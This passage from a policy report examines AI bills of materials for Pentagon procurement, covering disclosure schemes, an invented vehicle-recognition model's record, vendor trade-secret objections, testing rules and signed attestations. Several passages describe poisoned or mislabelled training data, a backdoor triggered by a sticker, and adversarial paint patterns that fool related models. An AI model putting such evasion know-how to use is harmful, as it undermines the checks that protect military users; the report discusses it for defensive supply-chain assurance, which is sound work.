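The case for the evaluation entry is weaker, because the office can and usually should test the model itself. The supplier's results still save time, and they are most useful when they are detailed, because an average can hide poor performance on one type of vehicle. If one vehicle in ten is a bus, a model that correctly names 98 percent of other vehicles and 40 percent of buses scores 92 percent overall (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 40 = 92.2). An office that knows the test conditions and the score for each vehicle type can focus its own tests on the model's weaknesses. It can also compare the model's later performance in the field with what the supplier claimed at delivery.

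The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists no separate element for accuracy. Its two performance elements cover security and operation, with examples such as robustness, uptime and latency. A supplier would have to mention the 92 percent in a description or link to a model card that includes it. Courtney puts performance metrics in the model card and adds the results of deliberate attacks. A small program office may not have the staff to carry out those attacks.

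The entry for licences and rights lets an office check, for example, whether the Navy may use a model that the Army paid for, which depends on the contract. Under government purpose rights, the government may use and modify an item and let other contractors do so for government work. Courtney notes that these rights should in principle cover every service. But the Pentagon buys many AI products as commercial items, often under the vendor's own licence, which may limit use to one program or certain users. Older contracts may also define the government's rights in terms of a single service's program.

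The base model has its own licence. Courtney warns that some popular pre-trained models have licence terms that are incompatible with commercial or government deployment, such as CC-BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that excludes commercial use. Lawyers could work out the office's position without an AI BOM by reading the contracts one by one, so for the main contract the entry mostly saves time. The entry matters more for the base model, because lawyers cannot check its licence if nobody has told them the model was used.

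### The schemes side by side

| Entry | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Courtney | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity and version | Name, identifier, version, date, producer, hash | Model card | AI package | Component of type "machine-learning-model" |
| Base model | Lineage, inside the model description | Separate list, with origins and licences | Link between packages, or free text | Model card |
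| Training data | Ten dataset elements | Data card: provenance, coverage, gaps | Dataset profile: type, size, collection, preparation | Component of type "data" |
| Labelling procedure | Labelling steps and tools | "Labeling methodology" | Could go under preparation | No AI property for it |
| Labelling firm | Not expressly | No | No dedicated field | No AI property for it |
| Training steps and settings | Training techniques, hyperparameters | Hyperparameters, infrastructure, checkpoints | Hyperparameters, free text | Hyperparameters, model card |
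| Software dependencies | Ordinary SBOM, plus infrastructure software | Separate list | Ordinary SBOM | Ordinary SBOM |
| Evaluation results | Security and operating measures | Performance and attack tests | Metrics, as names and values | Model card |
| Licences | Model and dataset | Pre-trained components | Compulsory for models and datasets | Licence fields |
| Government rights | No | For each component | No dedicated field | No AI property for it |

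None of the four expressly includes who labelled the data. The G7 group comes closest. Its provenance element covers the labelling steps and the "organizations contributing to the dataset elements", which a conscientious supplier could read as including labelling firms, but a less careful one could follow the whole list and leave them out. The three groups of AI properties that CycloneDX reserves cover models, tokenizers (which split text into pieces for a model) and prompts, but not labelling. The Institute for Security and Technology has fields for the data's supplier and creator, but not for its labeller. Radanliev and colleagues include annotation methods but not the annotators.

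The omission probably carries over from the SBOM, which was developed for code, where the people who matter are those who wrote or published a component. In the table, only Courtney covers the government's rights, which is unsurprising because the other schemes serve all kinds of buyers. Adding a field to a contract or file would easily close either gap.

### A filled-in record for the vehicle-recognition model

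A short record for the invented example might list the labelling firms, with Firm A as the vendor and Firm B as its subcontractor.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Record | Version 1, compiled and signed by the model developer at the end of training |
| Model | Vehicle recogniser, version 2.1; hash of the weights file attached |
| Base model | Open-weight image model, version 3, downloaded from its publisher; hash attached |
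| Base model's training data | General photographs; sources unknown, as the publisher has not disclosed them |
| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 stills from drone video, 25,000 from summer flights and 15,000 from winter flights; list of flights and a hash for each image attached |
| Labelling | Firm A: summer images. Firm B: winter images. Both drew boxes and named vehicle types; instructions attached |
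| Training settings | 16 images per batch, 30 passes, 75,000 adjustments, step size 0.001 |
| Training steps | Scripts attached, except one image-processing step, withheld as proprietary |
| Software | Twelve libraries, in an attached SBOM from the training stage |
| Evaluation | 4,000 further images, of which Firm A labelled the 2,500 summer ones and Firm B the 1,500 winter ones; 92 percent of vehicles named correctly |
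| Licences and rights | Base model: licence permits government use. Fine-tuned weights and labels: government purpose rights |

An office that read this record before accepting the model could see that Firm B had labelled every winter image, in the test set as well as the training set. The 92 percent score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model works in winter. The office could have its own analysts label a few hundred winter images and run the test again. If the model did badly on buses, the office would know which 15,000 labels to check first, and it could search its other records for Firm B. With only the score, it would have had no particular reason to look at winter or at buses.

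The record also has two gaps. Nobody in the chain of contracts can identify the sources of the base model's photographs, so the office can only decide whether to accept the risk. The developer knows the missing image-processing step but has chosen to withhold it. Without that step, the office can still find the bad labels and have them corrected, but it has to go back to the same developer to retrain the model in the same way.

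## The vendors' case on trade secrets and cost

The developer in the invented example withheld one image-processing step and disclosed nearly everything else, but many real companies would want to withhold nearly everything. Few have published what they told the Army in 2023, so their fullest public argument comes from a later dispute with a civilian agency. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that the Pentagon and other departments buy through, proposed standard terms for AI products. According to Nextgov's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks in GSA’s draft AI procurement guidance* (2026), the trade association BSA, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and IBM, warned that the terms would weaken contractors' intellectual property rights, reduce competition and raise the government's costs. GSA rewrote the clause in June,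 and BSA objected again in July.

GSA's rewritten clause covers only large language models and does not require an AI BOM. But a contractor would have to disclose the models it uses and pass terms on to the companies behind those models, which raises most of the same difficulties as an AI BOM would.

### The recipe

Companies mainly object that their mix of training data and their training settings are a recipe, and that a buyer who has it needs the company less. AFCEA reported that Bang conceded the risk of reverse-engineering when he first raised the idea of an AI BOM.

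Suppose the developer in the running example had tried 60 mixtures of summer and winter images before finding that five summer images to every three winter ones worked best. That finding fits on one line, and a rival who read it could skip 60 rounds of training and testing. The 40,000 image hashes in the same record would be almost useless to the rival. The length of an entry is therefore a poor guide to its value, and a summary card that included the mixture would not have protected the developer.

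When the contractor delivers the weights, the program office can copy the model exactly without knowing how it was made, so "reverse-engineering" is a slightly misleading name for the danger. Only the contract prevents such copying. With the recipe and the images, the office could have another company make the next model. A developer that hopes to sell the Army a Pacific version has good reason to prevent this, but without that option the office depends on one developer for every update. In August 2023 Bang promised that the Army would not reverse-engineer a product "to put you out of business", C4ISRNET reported. A company could believe him and still worry that the Army would look for a second supplier.

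The law firm Wiley described another fear in *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials* (2023), that a competitor might obtain the algorithm through the Army. Wiley understood the proposal to mean that companies would "turn over the underlying data and algorithms". In its formal request that October, the Army asked only for descriptions of the model and its data, so some of the early alarm may have been about a demand the Army never made.

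### Facts that only the supplier knows

Some companies could not complete the record even if they wanted to. A prime contractor can "flow down" the government's terms by writing them into its subcontracts, but BSA's July filing, *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), points out that a model developer is usually not a subcontractor. The developer sells to the whole market, often has no connection with the government contract, and has no reason to accept special terms. The contractor would have to flow the terms "up". BSA says that open-source developers "will not agree to government specific flowdown terms under any circumstances". Another trade association, NetChoice (2026), called the requirements in GSA's first draft "unworkable".

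Contractors also have little published information about training data to work from. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025 with only very brief accounts of the training data. A contractor that built on either model would have had almost nothing to put in the data section of its bill of materials.

BSA also describes a problem of "hidden lineage". Developers routinely fine-tune open models, relabel data, or distil a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs. Any of these steps can drop the ancestor's name from the documentation, although traces of the ancestor remain in the weights. BSA argues that contractors would have to examine the weights forensically and might still not get a definite answer. It also complains that GSA does not define where the search for ancestors should stop.

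This argument is strong for facts several steps upstream but weak for the contractor's own choices. The developer in the example may never learn which photographs trained its base model, but it knows which model it downloaded and which vendor it pays for labels. BSA accepts part of this and proposes that, instead of flow-down terms, contractors disclose the language models a customer uses directly, so that the government can make an informed choice. A similar rule for the vehicle recogniser would give the office the name of the finished model but perhaps not the name of the base model, which it would need if researchers found a backdoor in that model.

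Defense contractors have to investigate the origins of their AI models even without a bill-of-materials requirement. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Bradley, explains that Congress has barred contractors from using AI from companies under Chinese, Russian, North Korean or Iranian control. Bradley advises them to trace the ownership of every AI tool, including open-source base models.

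### False declarations

A record that a contractor signs is a statement to the government. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from a contractor that knowingly bills it on a false basis. Whistleblowers can bring the case themselves and keep a share of the money recovered. Bradley's examples of risky conduct include misrepresenting the origin or quality of training data.

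The Act applies to a contractor that knew its statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth, but not to one that made an honest mistake. A developer that writes "sources unknown" for its base model's photographs has made a true statement if it does not know the sources. The legal risk is greater if the form has no such option and someone enters a guess, or if a contractor repeats a supplier's claim that it has reason to doubt.

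BSA wants GSA to treat a contractor as having met its obligations if it reasonably relied on suppliers' documents and had no actual knowledge of a problem. That would protect a contractor whose supplier lied to it, but it could also protect one that deliberately avoided asking, unless contracting officers read "reasonably" strictly.

Withholding information also carries risk for vendors. Bradley warns that a contractor could face a claim over a poisoned dataset if the contamination was "knowable and undisclosed".

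### Cost, and help for attackers

The public argument about cost contains few figures. Much of the work is the same whatever the contract is worth, so the burden is clearest for a small firm. For example, if a first record took 200 hours at $150 an hour, it would cost $30,000, which is 10 percent of a $300,000 contract but 0.1 percent of a $30 million one. Updates add to the cost. BSA objects to GSA's proposal that contractors give 30 days' written notice of every material change, because suppliers update cloud and AI services continuously. The same objection would apply to requiring a record for every model version.

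The EU now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, report that small open-source teams wrote these summaries without being overburdened, which suggests that at least a brief record is manageable. But those teams work in the open and have no chain of defense subcontractors to consult, so a defense firm would probably find it harder.

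Trade associations raised similar objections to SBOMs. In September 2022 the Alliance for Digital Innovation (2022), BSA and two other groups urged senators to remove SBOM language from the annual defense bill. They argued that SBOMs would not yet be useful to agencies "because of a lack of standardization", as quoted in FCW's *Industry cautions on software security regs in the defense bill* (2022). In November a coalition that included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) again asked for more time. *Why Do SBOM Haters Hate?* (2023), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, responded to this kind of lobbying. By August 2024 Bang said that most of industry had come to accept SBOMs. Objections about immature formats may fade in the same way for AI BOMs, whose formats are younger. The trade secret objection is less likely to fade, because an AI BOM may contain instructions for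 making the product, which an SBOM does not.

There is also a security argument against the record. An attacker who learns that the vehicle recogniser descends from a particular open-weight model can download that model and search it for paint patterns that make a truck look like a bus. Patterns that fool one model often fool closely related models. A list of drone flights would also be sensitive, since it shows where the military has been looking. These are good reasons to restrict who sees the record and to avoid storing hundreds of records in one poorly defended place. They are weaker reasons to keep it from the program office, because an attacker who captures the product can often work out the base model by comparing weights.

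### What protects a secret in the Pentagon's hands

Under US law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secret without legal authority commits a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. A company can sue a private firm that misuses its secret, but it has less recourse against the government because the main federal statute for such suits exempts lawful activity by government bodies. The company would usually have to seek compensation afterwards for a broken contract or a taking of its property, by which time the information may no longer be secret.

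The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, protects companies' confidential information better than they sometimes fear. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the old requirement to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information now qualifies at least when a company keeps it private in practice and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company that marks its AI BOM as confidential and gets a written assurance has a good chance of keeping it from a competitor who requests it.

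Companies have better grounds for doubt about data rights, meaning what the Pentagon may do with information that it legitimately holds. The rules are in the DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal rules on government contracts, and they depend mainly on who paid for the work:

| Who paid for development | The Pentagon's usual rights in technical data |
|---|---|
| The company alone | Limited rights: use inside the government, with few exceptions |
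| Both | Government purpose rights, normally for five years and then unlimited |
| The government alone | Unlimited rights: it may give the data to anyone for any purpose |

One of the exceptions in the top row allows the Pentagon to show the data to its support contractors. They must protect it, and the owner can sue them if they do not, but a company may still not want the data shown to a firm that competes with it elsewhere. Companies also have to mark their data correctly, because the Pentagon presumes unlimited rights in data delivered without a restrictive marking.

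The Pentagon gets unlimited rights in the data it needs to install, operate or maintain a product, even one developed at private expense. That right excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data", and training settings look like process data, since they describe how the developer made the model. But the exclusion was written with factories in mind, and a program office could argue that it needs the settings to maintain a model that has to be retrained.

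Bradley thinks these categories are hard to apply to model weights and sometimes don't apply at all. It describes two problems. A company that uses one base model for commercial and government work may lose track of who paid for what, and the government may then claim unlimited rights. The government may also argue that it has broad rights in fine-tuned weights because it paid for the fine-tuning, even if the base model was wholly commercial. Bradley sees no clear answer to either problem in the regulations.

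Commercial licences are supposed to prevent such disputes. The Pentagon normally buys commercial software on the terms the vendor offers the public, unless those terms conflict with federal law or do not meet its needs. GSA's first draft gave companies reason to doubt that this practice would hold. The draft clause would have taken precedence over the seller's own terms, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *AI for Government* (2026). Wiley noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that the draft did not mention vendors' standard commercial terms.

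GSA backed down on much of this in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the first draft gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", while the new draft limits use to the purposes of the contract. Under the new draft, contractors keep ownership of their models and need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. BSA still objects to other terms, including an irrevocable licence.

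Copying the trade secret exemption into an AI BOM requirement would leave open the hardest question, which is who decides what counts as a trade secret. If the company decides, it could redact the data mixture, the settings and the labelling firms. If the program office decides, the company has to hand over the information, or at least describe it, before it knows whether the exemption applies.

### Which entries are secret

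The entries in the vehicle recogniser's record differ a great deal in how much a rival could learn from them.

| Entry | In the invented example | Is it usually secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's name | An open-weight image model, version 3 | Seldom |
| Hash of the weights | One line of characters | No |
| Software libraries | Twelve | Seldom |
| Labelling firms | Firm A and Firm B | Seldom, though a contract may forbid naming them |
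| Labelling instructions | How to tell a bus from a truck | Sometimes |
| Data sources | A list of flights | Depends on the source |
| Data mixture | Five summer images to three winter ones | Usually |
| Training settings | Step size 0.001, 30 passes | Often |
| Processing steps | The step that the developer withheld | Often |

A hash doesn't reveal how the developer trained the model, and the office already has the weights file. The name of an open-weight base model is not much of a secret either, because rivals can download the same model. A company may still want to hide the name if it has passed the model off as its own work. Bradley describes contractors that license a commercial model, present it as "proprietary" and bill for development work they never did, which can lead to a False Claims Act case. If a company resists naming its base model for that reason, the office has more reason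 to ask.

The labelling firm's name is commercially sensitive, like any supplier's name. A competitor might hire the firm, or guess from its specialities what the developer is working on. But the competitor could not learn from the name how to train a vehicle recogniser. The labelling instructions might help with that if the developer spent months working out how to treat half-hidden vehicles.

Training settings vary in how much they merit protection. A step size of 0.001 is a common starting point and hardly worth protecting, but a schedule that a company found after hundreds of trial runs may be one of its main assets. The case for secrecy is strongest for the data mixture and the methods of cleaning and selecting data.

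The mixture was also one of the more useful entries in the filled-in record, but the office could have learned what it needed from a coarser entry without the ratio, such as "Firm B labelled every winter image". An office that knows what decision an entry will inform can often accept less detail.

### Ways to disclose less

Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, advise manufacturers to ask for escrow, an outside security review or tiered disclosure when an AI vendor cannot reveal something directly. Program offices could use the same methods, each at some cost to the office.

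With tiered disclosure, the developer in the example might give the base model's name, the hash and the libraries to anyone in the Pentagon who uses the model. It would identify the data sources and labelling firms only to the program office, and give the settings only to two or three named engineers. This works for most entries, but the government has to keep the tiers separate for as long as it holds the record, which won't much reassure a company that distrusts the Pentagon's handling of data.

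The office could instead send an engineer to read the training logs on the developer's premises without taking a copy. The Pentagon would hold almost nothing it could leak, release or claim rights in. But if someone discovered two years later that Firm B had mislabelled its images, the office would have no logs to search and would have to remember which companies to visit again.

An outside assessor could read everything and report only the conclusions, for example that no labelling firm is under foreign control. A small program office without AI engineers might prefer this. But an assessor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. The office also could not search the records itself, so it would need the assessor to keep them and repeat searches on request.

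A developer can sometimes supply hashes instead of contents. The office can compare the hashes of its test images with the developer's list and find exact copies without seeing the training images. But hashing protects short secrets poorly. If the developer supplied only a hash of Firm B's name, the office could hash the name of every labelling firm it knew until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the name before hashing it and keeping the string private. It could reveal the string in a later dispute to prove which name it had recorded, but until then the office could not search for Firm B.

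Escrow fits the withheld image-processing step best. The developer deposits the script with a neutral agent, who releases it to the office if the developer goes bankrupt, stops supporting the model or breaks the contract. The office can then have someone else retrain the model in an emergency, and the developer otherwise keeps its secret. Someone has to check the deposit, because the office would otherwise not discover that the script was incomplete or outdated until it needed it.

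### The EU's template as a compromise

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out, field by field, what the summary must disclose. The Commission, which received more than 430 responses to its consultation, requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their legal rights, such as copyright, and otherwise lets providers keep their methods private.

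| Source of the data | What the provider must publish | What it may keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones | Names of the small ones |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether text, images or other types | Names of the sellers and datasets |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known | Names of the rest, which it describes in general terms |
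| Websites | The crawler's name, the dates, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content | The other domains |
| Users of its products | Which products supplied the data | The data itself |
| Output of other AI models | Names of models on the market | Details of how it used them |
| Data labelled by people it hired | A description in words | Names of the labelling firms |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type that the provider trained on. A provider that trained on 200 million public images would have to name any dataset of more than 6 million. Small companies have to list only the top 5 percent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider reports the total amount of data by ticking one of three ranges, which for images are under a million, a million to a billion, and over a billion. It does not have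 to give the exact mixture of data or any training settings. A company that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it added and names the original model.

The Commission therefore drew much the same line as the field-by-field test above, making the base model's name public and keeping the mixture private. It left out labelling firms, which matter more to a program office than to a copyright holder. A military version could require more disclosure, because a company would show the record to one customer under contract rather than to all its competitors.

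The rule took effect in August 2025, but compliance has been mixed. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, including one for Microsoft's Phi model but none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. More summaries appeared around August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned the safety and security of models, and the other, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks. By December *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the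 AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and listed another 46 models that appeared to need one.

Many of the public summaries of training data are thin. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires it. Most providers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version. The lab's grades reflect its own reading of the law, but it is easy to check whether a list is missing. Large companies have evidently found that they can publish something about their training data without losing their business, and that they can leave out required fields, at least until a regulator objects.

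The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the developer of the vehicle recogniser would not have to publish a summary of its training data even if a European army bought it. The publisher of the base model would have to publish one if it offers the model on the ordinary European market and the model is broad enough to count as general-purpose, whether or not armies also use it. A US program office could then use that summary to replace part of "sources unknown" in its own record with the names of the main public datasets and websites.

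## The case for testing and signed evidence over lists

An omitted field is easy to spot, as the EU's training summaries showed, but a false answer is much harder to catch. If the developer of the vehicle recogniser falsely wrote that Firm A had labelled every image, the program office would find nothing in the weights file to contradict it and would file the record with the others. Some security engineers therefore rely less on what a vendor writes about a model, and want the buyer to test the model and ask for signed evidence of how the developer made it.

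Few advocates of testing and signed evidence would do without a list altogether. Trail of Bits, whose reply to the Army is the most detailed published version of this position, considers AI BOMs an important part of AI security and offers its other techniques as additions. It disagrees with supporters of a full record about how much the record can do by itself.

### Trail of Bits' reply to the Army

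Trail of Bits already made tools that list a program's dependencies and look up their known flaws, and it credited these tools with helping defenders respond faster to new flaws. But in *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, Brown, Travers and Khlaaf warned the Army office behind Linchpin against treating a trained model as just another software component.

Brown and colleagues' main objection was that some important facts exist only while a model is training or running, such as the order in which the pipeline feeds images to the model. Two developers could use the same 40,000 images, libraries and settings and deliver matching records, yet an attacker who controlled the order in one pipeline could have corrupted that model. They also mentioned custom code inside a model, conversion of the weights to a more compact format, and replacement of the weights while the model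 is in use.

Researchers have since begun to record more of this as it happens. Radanliev and colleagues' software captures a model's state before it loads, while it runs and after it finishes. A developer can also record the random seed, the number the software uses to shuffle the images, so that engineers can reproduce their order. But if an attacker picked a harmful seed, the record would still look normal. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, which favours AI BOMs, conceded that they cannot fully capture a system's behaviour at a given moment. It sees the problem growing with AI agents, which may start up, call outside tools on someone's behalf and disappear when the task is done.

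Hardware was also missing from the Army's concept. AI systems run on specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which can have their own flaws, such as leaking data. Brown and colleagues wanted the AI BOM to include a hardware bill of materials. This gap has narrowed the most, because the G7 elements and SPDX 3.1 now allow for hardware, but these additions help only if the supplier has a hardware list to provide.

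Models that a contractor uses through an online service are harder to check. If the prime contractor sent each video frame to another company's server and got bounding boxes back, it would never hold the weights, so it could not hash or scan them, and the company could replace the model at any time. Brown and colleagues pointed out that the tools that compile an AI BOM have to run during data collection and training, which in this case happen at the other company. They added that an AI BOM describes a model but cannot prove that the model produced a particular answer.

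Little has changed, and the Pentagon's exposure may be growing. A January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary of War, which Courtney discusses, makes delivery of the latest models within 30 days of their public release "a primary procurement criterion". GSA's draft clause would at least tell a customer which language models a contractor uses. With only a model's name, the buyer can ask about the model but has no file to check.

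A scanner can match an SBOM's entries against databases of known flaws. The last gap is that nothing comparable existed for the step size, dataset or cleaning method in an AI BOM. Brown and colleagues found that existing AI databases mostly collected incidents and had no firm definition of a vulnerability. They asked for a machine-readable database with a strict definition.

They estimated that AI BOM tools would cost $2 million to $4 million to develop, and the database about the same. The total, $4 million to $8 million, is no more than the Army offered in follow-on contracts for a single prize competition that winter. They thought compiling an AI BOM by hand would be prohibitively expensive for all but trivial systems until the tools existed, partly because outside firms hold some of the information. They expected the cost per system to be negligible once the tools matured.

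Radanliev and colleagues' results suggest that the database is still missing. Their software checked 6,520 components from 17 data-science workflows and matched them to 181 known vulnerabilities, but it searched two databases of ordinary software flaws, neither of which would have listed a poisoned dataset. Compared with two established scanners, the system had 96.2 percent precision (the share of its reported matches that were correct) and 91.4 percent recall (the share of true matches that it found). It missed matches mainly because of undocumented dependencies and unclear version numbers, so even this well-developed kind of matching depends on a complete list.

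### What the Pentagon's testers need

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, sets rules for testing AI. It covers operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines how well it survives attack and destroys targets. Live-fire tests of AI systems must include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the model or extract information from it.

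The manual separates four kinds of data:

| Dataset | Purpose | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model on it | The 40,000 drone images |
| Validation | The developer uses it to choose settings | Similar images, set aside during training |
| Test | Developer and testers both use it to assess the finished model | The developer's 4,000 evaluation images |
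| Independent test | Testers assess the model on data that the developer never sees | New flights, some over terrain that the training images lack |

The independent test set must share no images with the other three. It should represent real operations and may include faulty or misleading inputs. The manual does not contain the wording that Courtney attributes to it, but its actual rule is at least as strict. The program manager and the testers jointly appoint a trusted agent, who helps build and maintain the test data.

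In the test strategy, program managers must also include model cards, with measured performance, and data cards, with the data's sources and annotation methods. Testers are supposed to help write the contract so that they get access to the training data, the weights and the training settings. The manual therefore depends on much of the information an AI BOM would contain. But testers get this information for an evaluation, while an AI BOM would stay on file for anyone in the program office to search.

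A good independent test answers a question that no list can, which is whether the model works. Its answer has limits that simple arithmetic shows. If a model fails on a fraction p of images, the chance that it passes n independent images without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than one image in 1,000, testers need this chance to be at most 5 percent when p = 0.001:

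0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

Testing 3,000 images without a failure would be enough, but only for images like those in the sample. A backdoor triggered by a certain sticker on a truck's roof would go undetected if none of the 3,000 images showed that sticker.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components". Small changes in input can change the output, the models are large and hard to interpret, and developers change them so often that a result may not apply to the next version. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and adding formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what a system will or will not do.

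Neither document deals properly with generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The manual excludes it until testing procedures mature, and the guidebook leaves its testing to later editions. Yet the newest public models, which the January memorandum calls for within 30 days, are mostly generative. In March 2026 the department issued a separate manual on cyber testing for all its systems (Jamison 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). That manual presumably covers generative systems too, but cyber testing checks whether an attacker can break into or disrupt a system, not whether its answers are reliable.

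Testers increasingly want to combine their evidence in an assurance case. The manual does not use the term, but Courtney takes a definition from the Pentagon's developmental testing office, which describes an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by test evidence, that a system is "sufficiently trustworthy" in a given range of conditions. For the vehicle recogniser, the main claim might be that analysts can rely on it for daytime video in northern Europe. One supporting claim would be that it recognises buses in snow, with an independent test as evidence. Another would be that the installed model is the one the testers examined, which requires a hash because a test cannot establish it.

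Courtney objects that each service sets its own standard of proof for assurance cases. The services have no joint rules on how many samples a test needs, which statistical methods count or which attacks testers should try. He also reports that getting approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer, compared with the 30 days in the January memorandum. Signed evidence may appeal to a buyer in a hurry because a computer can check it in seconds.

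### How signed evidence works

The process begins with the hash of the weights file. For an algorithm such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

A hash alone does not protect against an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash next to it. The developer therefore signs the hash. It has a pair of keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to its customers. With H(file) for the hash:

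signature = Sign(private key, H(file))

Verify(public key, H(received file), signature) = valid or invalid

The signature check succeeds only if the received file has the same hash as the original and the signature came from the matching private key. The office has to get the public key through a separate, trusted route. If the key arrived with the model, an attacker could replace the model, the signature and the key together.

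So far the office knows that it has the file the developer signed, but not how the developer made it. For that, each participant signs an attestation, a statement that it carried out a given step on given inputs with a given result. In the invented example, the attestations might look like this:

| Step | Signed by | Inputs, by hash | Result, by hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label summer images | Firm A | 25,000 images | Label file A |
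| Label winter images | Firm B | 15,000 images | Label file B |
| Process images | Developer | All images, both label files, the processing script | Training set |
| Train | Developer | Training set, base model, settings | Weights |
| Deliver | Prime contractor | Weights | Installed file |

On receipt, the office's software computes the hash of the installed file and compares it with the last row. It checks every signature and then works backwards, confirming that each input matches the result of an earlier step. If someone altered Firm B's labels on the way to the developer, the hash in the developer's attestation would differ from the one Firm B signed.

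Attestations could also ease the dispute over trade secrets. The developer in the example withheld its image-processing script, but it can sign the script's hash without showing the contents. If it places the script in escrow, the escrow agent can hash the deposited copy and confirm that it is the version the developer used.

A similar technique, the Merkle tree, saves space when there are thousands of files. The developer hashes each of the 40,000 images, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This takes 16 rounds of pairing, because 2¹⁶ = 65,536 is the first power of two above 40,000. The developer signs only the final hash. If the office asks about a particular image, the developer can prove that it was in the set by supplying that image and at most 16 other hashes (about 512 bytes), without revealing the other images.

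Free tools exist for the simpler steps. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its *model-signing* tool in 2025. It hashes the files in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. By default it uses Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity and enters it in a public log, so developers don't have to protect a permanent private key. A defense supplier that doesn't want its releases in a public log can use its own key instead. For the earlier steps, software engineers have in-toto, a format for signed statements about each stage of a build. Developers can adapt it to model training.

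A signed statement can still be false. Firm B could, in good faith, sign for 15,000 images in which every bus is labeled "truck". A dishonest developer could train on one dataset and attest to another. The office could try to catch this by repeating the training, but according to the testing manual, the same data can produce different models in different runs, so a mismatch would prove little. The usual remedy is to have the automated pipeline generate the attestations and sign them with a key that the developer's staff cannot access. The office must then trust whoever runs the pipeline, which is better than trusting whoever filled in the form.

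### Trials of verifiable records

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, November 2025) gives the best account of moving from a list to checkable evidence. The paper comes from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre that does much of its work for the military, and describes three pilot studies that led to the AI Risk Scanning framework.

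The team's first pilot, Smurf, produced an AI BOM, a form with ten categories ranging from training data to ethical considerations. Completing it did not give the team a better understanding of a model's security. Many answers relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand was too slow for large numbers of models.

In the second pilot, OPAL, the team used the form on the laboratory's internal AI platform and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions were about information that Meta had not published. The team concluded that a form should focus on verifiable information, tie each question to a specific threat and accept "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. It also recommended separate questions for developers, who control the training data, and for organisations that run a model, which control the servers and updates.

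The third pilot replaced most of the form with automated scans. Only eight of the framework's 41 fields are compulsory. They cover the model's name, identifier, version and licence, a hash of every file, and checks that loading the model will not run hidden code. The hidden-code checks matter because some common model file formats can contain instructions that run when a computer opens the file.

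Nathanson and colleagues tried the scans on a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The software blocked a file in an unsafe format and, by comparing hashes, rejected another in which they had altered a single byte. But the framework requires hashes and only recommends signatures, so an office that received both the files and the hashes from the same compromised source would not detect the tampering.

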